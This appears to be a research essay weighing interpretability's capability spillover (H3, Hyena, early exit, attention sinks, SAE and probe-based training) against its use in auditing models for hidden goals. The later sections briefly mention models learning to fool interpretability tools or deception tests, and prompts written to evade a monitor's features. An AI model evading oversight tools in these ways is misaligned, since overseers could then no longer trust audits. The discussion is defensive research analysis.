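output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformations of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first SSM stores recent tokens by shifting its summary one place at each step, so that (a, b, c) becomes (0, a, b). Multiplying by *V* passes the "2" to the second SSM because "a" came just before it. The second SSM stores the "2" for the rest of the text, and multiplying by *Q* outputs it when "a" appears again.

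The table gives accuracy on the tests for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier SSM | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier SSM | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
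| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Interpretability influenced H3, since the designers used the tests to decide what to build. But they took the multiplications from linear attention, an existing method. The last two rows show that keeping two attention layers mattered more than passing the tests. Gated State Spaces failed both tests, yet with two attention layers it did almost as well as the H3 hybrid. Fu and colleagues report that H3 hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers, but the speedup comes from the fixed-size summary, which SSMs already had.

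Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) were more open about drawing on interpretability when they designed Hyena, H3's successor. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, they chose their tests from "recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and used them to identify which properties of attention a replacement should keep. Hyena alternates multiplications like those in H3 with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole text. With 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. The Hyena operator ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

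### What the recall tests had missed

Hyena had matched older transformers but did worse than a more modern one. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data. Among those with about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, against 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3.

They then looked for the words that caused the gap. If "Hakuna Matata means no worries" appears earlier in a text, a model should predict "worries" after a second "Hakuna Matata means no". Tokens like this, which complete a pair seen earlier in the text, made up 6.4% of the data but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

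This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had passed tests of this skill, but those tests were too easy. Each text had only one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with several questions at varying positions and a large vocabulary. They proved that architectures like Hyena need wider layers to solve MQAR as texts get longer, while attention doesn't. Hyena's convolutions apply the same weights whatever the text contains, so they cannot adjust to how far back the answer is. Hybrids that added attention only where a text repeated itself closed up to 97.4% of the gap.

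The diagnosis needed only the models' predictions, sorted by whether a pair of tokens had occurred before. Interpretability gave researchers one reason to think that recall mattered, but they had others. *Zoology* traces work on associative recall back to 1969, and researchers were using recall to test neural networks by 2014. Architecture designers might well have adopted such tests without hearing of induction heads.

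By 2026, H3 and Hyena were mainly of historical interest. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a hard version of associative recall with 32 pairs. The best H3 model gave the right answer a probability of 1.8%, and the best Hyena model 29.9%. Transformers reached 100% and Mamba 90.3%. Based, a newer architecture whose designers had used recall tests, reached 98.9%.

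Mamba's designers also used artificial tests. In *Mamba* (2023), gating like H3's only partly solved a task that required copying some tokens and ignoring others. Letting the state space model's own updates depend on the input solved it easily. Mamba's latest successor, *Mamba-3* (2026), attributes its improvements to state space model theory.

The tests have outlasted the architectures. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) use MQAR to compare new designs, and *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses Fu and colleagues' induction task. Designers also still keep some attention in their models. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), frontier models that use linear attention combine it with either a few ordinary attention layers or attention limited to recent tokens.

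*Mechanistic Evaluation* also shows a more direct way interpretability can help designers. The researchers changed a key in the text so that the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activations at one position to see whether the answer came back. This revealed where each architecture stored the association between key and answer. Mamba relied on a short convolution, a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens, and could not learn the task without it. This matters to a designer considering removing the convolution to save computation. So far the method has explained existing architectures but has not produced a new one.

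### The logit lens and early exit

A transformer normally runs every layer for every token, even when the next word is obvious. Early exit saves computation by stopping at a middle layer once the prediction seems settled.

The same operation is used as an interpretability tool called the logit lens (2020). It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which token the model would predict there. It is the Jacobian lens without the matrix *J*. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) points out that reading a layer this way is equivalent to exiting the model at that layer.

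However, Elhoushi and colleagues trace early exit to image-recognition networks of 2016 and 2017, so it did not come from the logit lens. Ideas have also passed from efficiency research to interpretability. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the logit lens as "an early exiting technique" and develops a replacement because the original was unreliable on some models.

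The best evidence for a causal contribution from interpretability comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, they showed how feed-forward layers gradually build a prediction, and used this finding to write a simple early-exit rule that saved a modest 20% of computation on average.

Elhoushi and colleagues, at Meta, used a similar analysis mainly to estimate how much computation they could save. On one programming prompt, Llama 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to settle on a token, so even a perfect rule for stopping early would have saved only about 26%. They therefore developed a training method that skips layers at random, later ones more often, and trains the output step to work from every layer. When the model generates text, its early layers draft several tokens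 and the remaining layers check them together. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster. The speedup comes mostly from the training method and from this way of drafting and checking, which already existed in a version with two separate models.

Skipping later layers can save less computation in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an idealised exit rule that was given advance information about how closely each layer's output would match the final one. The table shows the share of layers the rule could skip while keeping the loss of accuracy to about five percentage points, on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and on school mathematics (GSM8K).

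| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the trend. Wei and colleagues think better training and newer architectures leave fewer redundant layers. Their figures are for models not trained for early exit, so they don't show that LayerSkip's method has stopped working.

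*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes two practical obstacles to early exit: checking whether a prediction has settled requires a large calculation, and skipped layers leave gaps in the stored information that later tokens need. *SpecBound* (2026) avoids the second problem by using early exit only to draft tokens. The full model then checks the drafts, so the output is identical to what the full model would have produced alone.

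### Attention sinks

Attention sinks have persisted longer in current models. An attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in each layer, gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. When a head that detects names processes text without any, most of the weight usually goes to the first token, whatever that token means, which makes it an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

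*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) credits a 2023 method called StreamingLLM with revealing the pattern. The pattern mattered because models store information about every token they have read, and developers save memory on long texts by discarding the oldest tokens. Discarding the first token also removes the place where many heads put their unused attention, so methods for long texts often keep the first few tokens along with the most recent ones.

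Looking at attention weights is a simple form of interpretability, and here it led to a practical gain without requiring a full explanation first. Su and colleagues date practical uses of attention sinks from 2023, studies of their mechanism from 2024, and systematic attempts to remove them from 2025.

One way to remove them is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a number calculated from the input. This number can be close to 0 when the head's output isn't useful. Su and colleagues report that gating improves performance and reduces the damage from storing a model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba adopted it in Qwen3-Next.

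It is less clear that interpretability led to this design. Su and colleagues describe the redesigns as building on mechanistic insights. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, published after Qwen3-Next, says the reason for the gains was still unclear and proposes that a sink already works as a hidden gate. If a sink takes 0.9 of a head's attention and carries almost no information, the head's output shrinks to about a tenth, much as it would with a gate of 0.1. Designers knew about sinks and wanted to remove them, but this explanation of why removing them helps came later.

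### Which tools these cases used

| Case | What the researchers used | Overlap with audits |
|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Analysis of circuits in small transformers, then artificial tests | Very little |
| *Zoology* | Model predictions, artificial tests and proofs | Very little |
| *Mechanistic Evaluation* | Restoring activations in small models | Some: auditors also change activations to test causes |
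| Early exit | The logit lens and related analysis | Some: AuditBench included the logit lens, which helped little |
| Attention sinks | Attention weights | Little |

None of these gains came from SAEs, attribution graphs or automatic labels, partly because of timing. H3 and Hyena appeared before SAEs became a standard tool for language models, and Anthropic published its current method for attribution graphs only in 2025. The early cases therefore provide little evidence about how useful those tools could be to a developer. The Qwen Team's work on training data is better evidence because it used SAEs directly.

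The early cases show that interpretability research can influence model design through a published idea, without anyone reusing its software. An audit could spread ideas in the same way, but a finding about how one model hides a goal would probably interest fewer designers than induction heads. Induction heads concern how models copy from their prompts, which matters for almost every task.

### Choosing what a model learns

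Training on internal signals is a more direct way to use interpretability to improve a model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains how the company's "intentional design" might let developers accept some of what a training example would teach a model and reject the rest.

The essay's example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach both habits. Goodfire separates them with an SAE. Training computes a gradient, *g*, which indicates how changes to the activations would affect the loss. For each feature *i*, with strength *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, the company calculates

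contribution of feature *i* = average over tokens of *f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *g*)

The features' automatic labels then show which contributions concern mathematics and which concern pirates. A developer could ask in plain language for the model to stop talking like a pirate, and an algorithm could block the pirate-related changes.

This method would use SAEs and feature labels, the same tools an audit uses, to improve training. Goodfire concedes that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the habit. Goodfire says other algorithms work, but its essay gives no measurements for them. It also acknowledges that more ordinary methods could solve the pirate example. Its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours.

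Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic about these techniques, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, reports that they consider them immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today. The interview also describes a result with more obvious capability value. Goodfire researchers identified weights that a model used mainly to memorise facts, and removing them improved its performance on some reasoning tasks.

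### Rewarding a model with a probe

The company has published detailed results for one form of training on internal signals. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and checking facts with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they replaced the fact-checker with probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B.

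First, Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them online. The researchers used these results to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes judged the retractions and corrections. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

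The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes much more than a change to the model's weights:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of its answer more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved false claims directly | 13 |

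For each alarm, the system also generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose one, though it did only slightly worse without this step. The most informative baseline is the model without reinforcement learning, which achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same alarms and inserted corrections, more than half of the headline result.

The system detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

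The clearest gain was in cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When choosing among 256 responses, the probes also outperformed Gemma's grading of its own responses by nearly 15 percentage points. That comparison used responses from the untrained model, so it doesn't show how well Gemma's grades would have worked as training rewards. Gemini graded the final results using much the same procedure that produced the probes' training data. This may have favoured the probes, although the researchers checked Gemini's judgements by hand.

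Training did not make the model more capable in general. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks stayed within one point of the original. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not avoid mistakes by becoming vague. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's definitions, the retractions improve calibration or honesty, while the corrections improve accuracy and so count as a capability gain. A customer would value both, and a method that makes rewards about 90 times cheaper would be valuable for other tasks if it worked on them. The researchers suggest using it to make a model's code or reasoning less wordy without reducing performance.

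This case overlaps with audits more than the architecture cases do, because lie detectors are often probes too. It also carries the risk Dubach raised about NLAs, since the model could learn to fool the tool instead of correcting the fault. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. The trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not its activations. After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations, though the researchers say more training might change this.

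*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* is a forum discussion about whether training on any interpretability technique eventually makes that technique less reliable. One participant defends training on interpretability under certain conditions but does not endorse Goodfire's version. Goodfire suggests training with tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, and reserving others, such as activation oracles, for testing the finished model. The company calls this hypothetical and notes that if the tools rest on the same assumptions, a model that learned to evade one might also evade the other.

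### Two readings of the record

A 2023 forum case study of *Hungry Hungry Hippos* presented H3 as the first real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It also quoted the Hyena paper's acknowledgements, which say the project would not have been possible without research on how transformers work. In a related discussion, one critic argued that exploratory interpretability mostly helps capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve than safety and more people work on them. The critic recommended studying narrower subjects, such as models' values.

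H3 supports part of this warning. Anthropic published a general finding, and within a year outside researchers had used it to design a more efficient architecture. But another participant replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little. That describes H3 well, since its designers could draw on linear attention and older recall tests, and other architectures soon overtook it.

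In another forum exchange in 2023, one participant argued the opposite, that transparency research had produced almost no capability side effects. They challenged critics to name a substantial state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, provided it delivered what its paper promised. Within the year, *Zoology* showed that Hyena fell short of modern transformers, so the example did not meet the challenge.

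The challenge sets a high bar, though, and research can have side effects without decisively influencing the state of the art. Geva and colleagues' exit rule saved computation in 2022, before the exchange. Developers have since used attention sinks to handle long texts, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) argues more broadly that the history of efficient attention cannot be understood without interpretability. The proponent also relied on benchmark comparisons like those Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which would have missed induction heads for the same reason they miss SAEs.

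The claim of almost no side effects was therefore nearly true of leading models in 2023, but it no longer describes the field. Most of the newer evidence comes from developers, such as Goodfire and the Qwen Team, who set out to use interpretability for training. Their gains are still modest, but they depend much more than H3 or Hyena did on tools that auditors also use.

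## How much of the shared tools' spillover belongs to audits

Alibaba and Goodfire use SAEs to develop models, while auditors use them to look for hidden goals. When SAEs help improve a model, anyone judging the audits has to decide how much of that gain to count against them. That share should include any gain that depended on the audits' support for the tool, but not gains from work that commercial users would have paid for anyway.

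### A formula and an invented example

An audit programme's spillover has a direct part and a part that comes through shared tools:

spillover = *D* + *s*₁*V*₁ + *s*₂*V*₂ + …

*D* is the capability gain from the audits' own findings, such as the faulty training examples that caused Claude's replies in Russian. Each *V* is one tool's capability value, meaning how much more capable or cheaper it makes models across all its users. Each *s* is the share of that value attributed to the audits, from 0 to 1.

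Nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale, so the formula can't give a real total. It is still useful for separating disagreements about how much SAEs help developers (*V*) from disagreements about who is responsible for that help (*s*).

There are three plausible rules for setting *s*:

- **Share of use.** If 40 of every 100 projects that use the tool are audits, the audits carry 40% of its value.
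- **Counterfactual share.** The audits carry only the part of the tool's progress that would not have happened without their demand. If a tool stays useful for five years and the audits brought it forward by six months, that is 10%.
- **Whole value.** If the audit programme commissioned the tool, the audits carry 100%.

Suppose *D* is 0.5 and the audits use one tool with a capability value of 10. The alternative is a study of model architecture with the same safety benefit and a spillover of 5. These numbers are invented.

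| Rule | Audits' spillover | Compared with the architecture study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use, 40% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.5 | Slightly lower |
| Counterfactual share, 10% | 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 | Much lower |
| Whole value, 100% | 0.5 + 1 × 10 = 10.5 | More than twice as high |

The two projects tie when 0.5 + 10*s* = 5, so the break-even share is 45%. The share of use is 40%, close enough that counting a few more projects as audits could reverse the ranking under that rule.

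The comparison depends as much on the tool's value, *V*, as on the share credited to audits. If *V* were 4 instead of 10, audits would have the lower spillover even if all of *V* were credited to them, and if *V* were 50, they would have the higher spillover even at 10%. The modest gains measured from SAEs so far suggest a low value, but developers have only recently begun to use SAEs in training.

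The comparison also assumes equal safety benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika care about the balance between safety and capabilities, so audits with 2.1 times the architecture study's safety benefit would match it even under the whole-value rule. The comparison should also count the architecture study's share of the spillover from any tools and earlier research it relies on; otherwise it is biased against the audits.

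### Responsibility and consequences

Environmental analysts face the same problem when a product is made with electricity from a shared grid. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, distinguishes two ways to handle it. An attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to the product, using the grid's average pollution per unit of electricity. A consequential assessment estimates how those burdens change because people make and use the product, ideally using the pollution from the extra power the grid supplies in response. A Danish government report, *Market information in life cycle assessment* (2003), summarizes the first approach as the question "Who shall we blame" and the second as the question of what will happen if we do or don't act.

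Share of use is an attributional rule, and counterfactual share is a consequential one. The whole-value rule is a special case of counterfactual share. Ekvall says that a consequential assessment should include an entire production system if the decision-maker can completely shut it down or replace it. An audit programme that commissions a tool is in a similar position only if nobody else would have built the tool. If a company would have built the same tool a year later, crediting audits with 100% of its value is too much.

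Audits' share of the tools' use depends on the unit of measurement. Analysts face the same choice when they divide a refinery's pollution among its products, which they can do by mass, energy or price. Ekvall defends price because expected profit is usually the reason for running the process, but he says it works less well for something like a municipal wastewater plant, which isn't run for profit. SAEs are developed both with and without a profit motive. Goodfire sells services based on interpretability, while Google DeepMind gave its SAEs away. Audits might account for a large share of the published projects that use SAEs but a tiny share of the revenue.

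Counterfactual shares are harder to estimate. Even for electricity, which has detailed market data and computer models, Ekvall concludes that nobody can really know what happens when demand rises or falls slightly.

Counterfactual shares can also add up to less or more than 100%. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. But if two donors are both needed for a project worth 15, each can claim the full 15, for a total of 30.

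*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) shows how a shared facility can cause similar problems. In its example, three towns can build a joint water supply for $10.6 million.

| Town | Cost of its own facility | Extra cost of adding it to the other two | Its charge if the towns divide the cost by water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6.5 million | $5.3 million | $7.42 million |
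| B | $4.2 million | $2.6 million | $2.544 million |
| C | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.636 million |

If each town paid only the extra cost of including it, the towns would raise $8.2 million and leave $2.4 million unpaid. Splitting the cost in proportion to use would cover everything, but town A would pay more than its own facility would cost. Young and colleagues therefore discuss limits on each town's payment, from the extra cost of including it up to the cost of going alone.

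The same limits make sense for a shared tool. The audits' share should be at least the capability value they added and at most the value of the tool auditors would have built by themselves. For example, auditors working alone might have built only SAEs fitted to model organisms, which are of little use to developers. If so, a usage-based share above the upper limit would attribute to the audits improvements that only developers wanted.

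Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each party with the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined. In the invented example, developers alone would have produced 9 of the tool's 10 units of value. If auditors alone would have produced a tool worth 6, they add 6 when they come first and 1 when they come second, so their share is the average, 3.5. Their total spillover is then 4, less than the architecture study's 5. It would exceed 5 only if a tool built by auditors alone would have been worth more than 8.

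Shapley values always add up to the total, but they depend on how one groups the parties. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. After comparing Shapley values with several other methods, Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best, and that the choice depends on context and on how reliable the information is.

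### Choosing a rule for the decision

The counterfactual share is the right choice for one more audit with existing tools. Someone who downloads Gemma Scope to check a model for hidden goals did not cause Google DeepMind to train it. The audit's share of the tools' spillover is therefore close to zero, which leaves little to count beyond its direct spillover. Adding a share based on use would make the audit look worse, but cancelling the audit would not prevent any of the capability gains included in that share.

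A funder deciding whether to pay for a new tool has more influence, so it is sensible to start with the whole value and reduce it by the chance that somebody else would build an equivalent. With a break-even share of 45%, the audits compare well with the architecture study if that chance is above 55%. That chance is probably high for SAEs and automatic labels, which companies already use to develop models, and lower for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The funder should therefore be slower to dismiss spillover from a new kind of activation reader than from another set of SAEs.

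The safety benefit must also be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Barez and colleagues recommend that investors estimate how much a large interpretability project would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources. A funder who reduces the spillover to 10% because a tool would have appeared anyway cannot also take credit for all the audits that the tool makes possible.

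Counterfactual shares can mislead when setting priorities for a whole field. Suppose that auditors, researchers who monitor deployed models and researchers who study hallucinations all use the same SAEs. Any two of these groups would keep the tool going without the third, so each has a counterfactual share near zero, although the tool might lose much of its support if all three stopped. Sempere describes a similar case in which ten people release copies of a harmful model. Each person does no counterfactual harm, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but together they do cause harm.

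Whoever sets the field's priorities should first estimate how much the safety groups together add to the tool's capability value, then split that amount among them in proportion to their use. If the three groups together add 5 of the tool's 10 units of capability value and audits make up 60% of their use, audits are assigned 3 units, bringing their total spillover to 3.5. This method makes the groups' shares sum to their combined contribution and leaves out what developers would have built without any of them.

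An organisation could also choose whichever rule makes its own work look best, so it should choose the rule that fits the decision before it estimates the shares.

### Existing tools and many small audits

A single audit that uses existing tools adds almost no spillover. But SAEs trained for one model seldom work on a separately trained one, so auditors of new models will keep needing new SAEs. Ekvall distinguishes short-term effects on how much people use existing power stations from long-term effects on whether companies build or close them. Similarly, an audit that uses an existing SAE has almost no short-term effect on capabilities, but its long-term effect depends on whether it makes anyone more likely to train the next SAE.

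Even if that probability is tiny for one audit, the expected effect may not be negligible. Ekvall gives the example of lighting one house. The lighting is very unlikely to trigger the construction of a power station, but if it did, the station would add far more capacity than the house uses. Multiplying the small probability by the large added capacity gives an expected increase equal to the house's own consumption.

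Audits could work the same way. Suppose a developer trains a new set of SAEs after every 50 requests from auditors. An auditor who doesn't know which request will trigger the next set should count each one as a fiftieth of a set.

This calculation does not require holding each auditor responsible for what all auditors do together. In his 1988 draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit withdrew his earlier claim that we must sometimes appeal to such joint effects, and argued that we never need to. That holds at least for audits, because the expected effect of each request already includes the small chance of a large result.

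The reply is stronger when the supply doesn't respond to demand. Ekvall gives two such cases for electricity: a system that already has too much capacity, and one where governments or companies expand capacity for political or strategic reasons. Alibaba's SAEs resemble the second case, since the company would have reason to train more for its own models even if auditors didn't ask for them, but Anthropic's NLAs resemble it much less.

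### The defender's advantage

Another reply is that audits do support the tools, but the tools help safety more. Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, takes this idea from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous to study it certainly create a danger, but they may never produce a working vaccine. Better masks and ventilation protect people without giving an attacker anything new. Hobbhahn thinks many interpretability tools are more like masks.

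Hobbhahn's main reason is that safety benefits come sooner. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its developers can act on that immediately, such as by turning the model off. Developers who want a more capable model still have to invent the improvement. They can also make progress by trying changes and keeping whatever raises a score, without knowing why it works. But Hobbhahn doubts that anyone can align a model in the long run without understanding it in detail.

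He also thinks general methods have a clearer advantage than close studies of a single phenomenon. His argument is about the balance between safety and capabilities, so a general tool could still favour safety even if its additional uses in model development produce a large spillover. In the formula, this is a reason to expect a higher safety benefit, not a lower *s*.

The evidence since 2022 weakens his main reason. In AuditBench, some tools produced useful evidence that the auditing agent failed to use, so safety benefits can also take further work. The further work needed for capabilities can be small. Swift and Psounis used a public SAE and one server to choose training data, though with mixed results. Researchers could test the argument directly by giving a team of auditors and a team of model developers the same new tool and budget, then comparing what each achieved.

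Hobbhahn soon took a less favourable view. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought that a tool's potential to improve capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, capability gains up to 2023 may have been small only because the tools were not yet good enough for either purpose. A commenter on their post called it "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and for bombs.

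If the two benefits do rise together, a better SAE increases both, so the defender's advantage is no reason for auditors to ignore the SAE's spillover. They could still prefer SAEs to research with a worse balance between the two benefits.

### Ways to audit with less spillover

Auditors can reduce *s* by reusing public tools. They are then responsible only for their direct spillover and the value of any improvements they contribute. But they can examine only models that already have such tools, and these are mostly open models rather than the newest commercial ones.

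They can also reduce *V* by building narrower tools. Suppose a probe for one kind of lie has a capability value of 1. Even if all of that value is attributed to the audits, their spillover is only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 10.5 for a commissioned general tool. The probe therefore has the better balance of safety benefit to spillover unless it provides less than a seventh of the general tool's safety benefit. That could happen in a hidden-objective audit, because probes often fail on lies unlike their training examples. The method behind a narrow probe can also have broader uses. Goodfire used much the same technique to make training rewards about 90 times cheaper.

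Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think it is much safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve it. They also think tools that explain a model to people are safer than tools that explain a model to itself, which might help it improve its own design. Hidden-objective audits mostly study values, the safer subject. They are less clearly safe on the second count, because activation readers are often copies of the model they interpret and AI agents increasingly do the auditing.

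A third option is to publish an audit's finding but keep the tool private. According to Hobbhahn and Chan, interpretability research can improve capabilities directly, inspire someone else's capabilities research, or supply tools that speed up such research. Withholding the tool blocks only the last of these routes. It would not have prevented H3, whose designers needed only a published idea, but it would have mattered more for Swift and Psounis, who needed the SAE itself.

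### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. They found no general answer on whether to publish. Publishing lets more people work on alignment, brings in new researchers and makes authors take more care. But nobody can reliably withdraw an idea from the internet, and most machine-learning researchers who read it will care more about capabilities than alignment.

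Hobbhahn and Chan's main criterion is how easily a result advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They say researchers should choose an audience on that basis, from a few trusted colleagues to an alignment forum, a preprint server or a major conference. They advise the most caution with basic insights into how networks work, which could change how developers design or train models. They see less risk in detection methods such as probes, and very little in another example of a known kind of finding. They also warn that five harmless publications are poor evidence that a sixth will be harmless, because a few findings have most of the impact.

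By these criteria, auditors can usually publish what they found. A developer doesn't learn how to build a better model from the discovery that one model flatters its reward model. New general methods, such as the first NLA, are harder to judge.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argues for closed research. He supports interpretability and thought then that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected the field to find such insights before it succeeded enough to matter for safety, and thought it would need to become private before finding them. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that closure would slow research and hinder the field's growth.

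Others in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publishing was clearly better. One argued that because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publishing would help safety's relative progress unless interpretability was unusually useful for capabilities. The participant saw no evidence that it was. There is more evidence now, from developers who use SAEs in training. But the SAE method, the code and many trained dictionaries are already public, so secrecy could make a difference only for new methods.

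Restricting access to the tools would also make them worse. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that software improves through thousands of small changes by its users. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good interpretability libraries that everyone uses. This might be a good trade for audits if people used the libraries to find dangerous models, but developers could just as freely use them to look for performance gains.

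Secrecy does the most harm by preventing outside checking. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of how small networks learn group operations from abstract algebra. The second study found the first one's explanation incomplete and offered another, and the third found both incomplete. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent. Deception audits have needed outside checking too. Cooney and colleagues discovered the error in the alarm threshold of Apollo's lie detector because Apollo had released its code.

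Another reason for auditors to keep some things private is to stop models or their developers from defeating the audit. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers might train against published deception tests until their models pass without becoming honest, and suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Barez and colleagues add that attackers could write prompts that avoid activating the features a monitor is known to use. They recommend that researchers work with developers to fix a deployed model's weaknesses before publishing the details, but do not think these dangers justify restricting interpretability research itself.

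An auditor could publish the method and the results, keep the exact test examples private, and let an independent group run the detector on new cases. This would preserve most of the outside checking and make the detector harder to evade, but it would do little to reduce capability spillover, because developers could still reuse the method.
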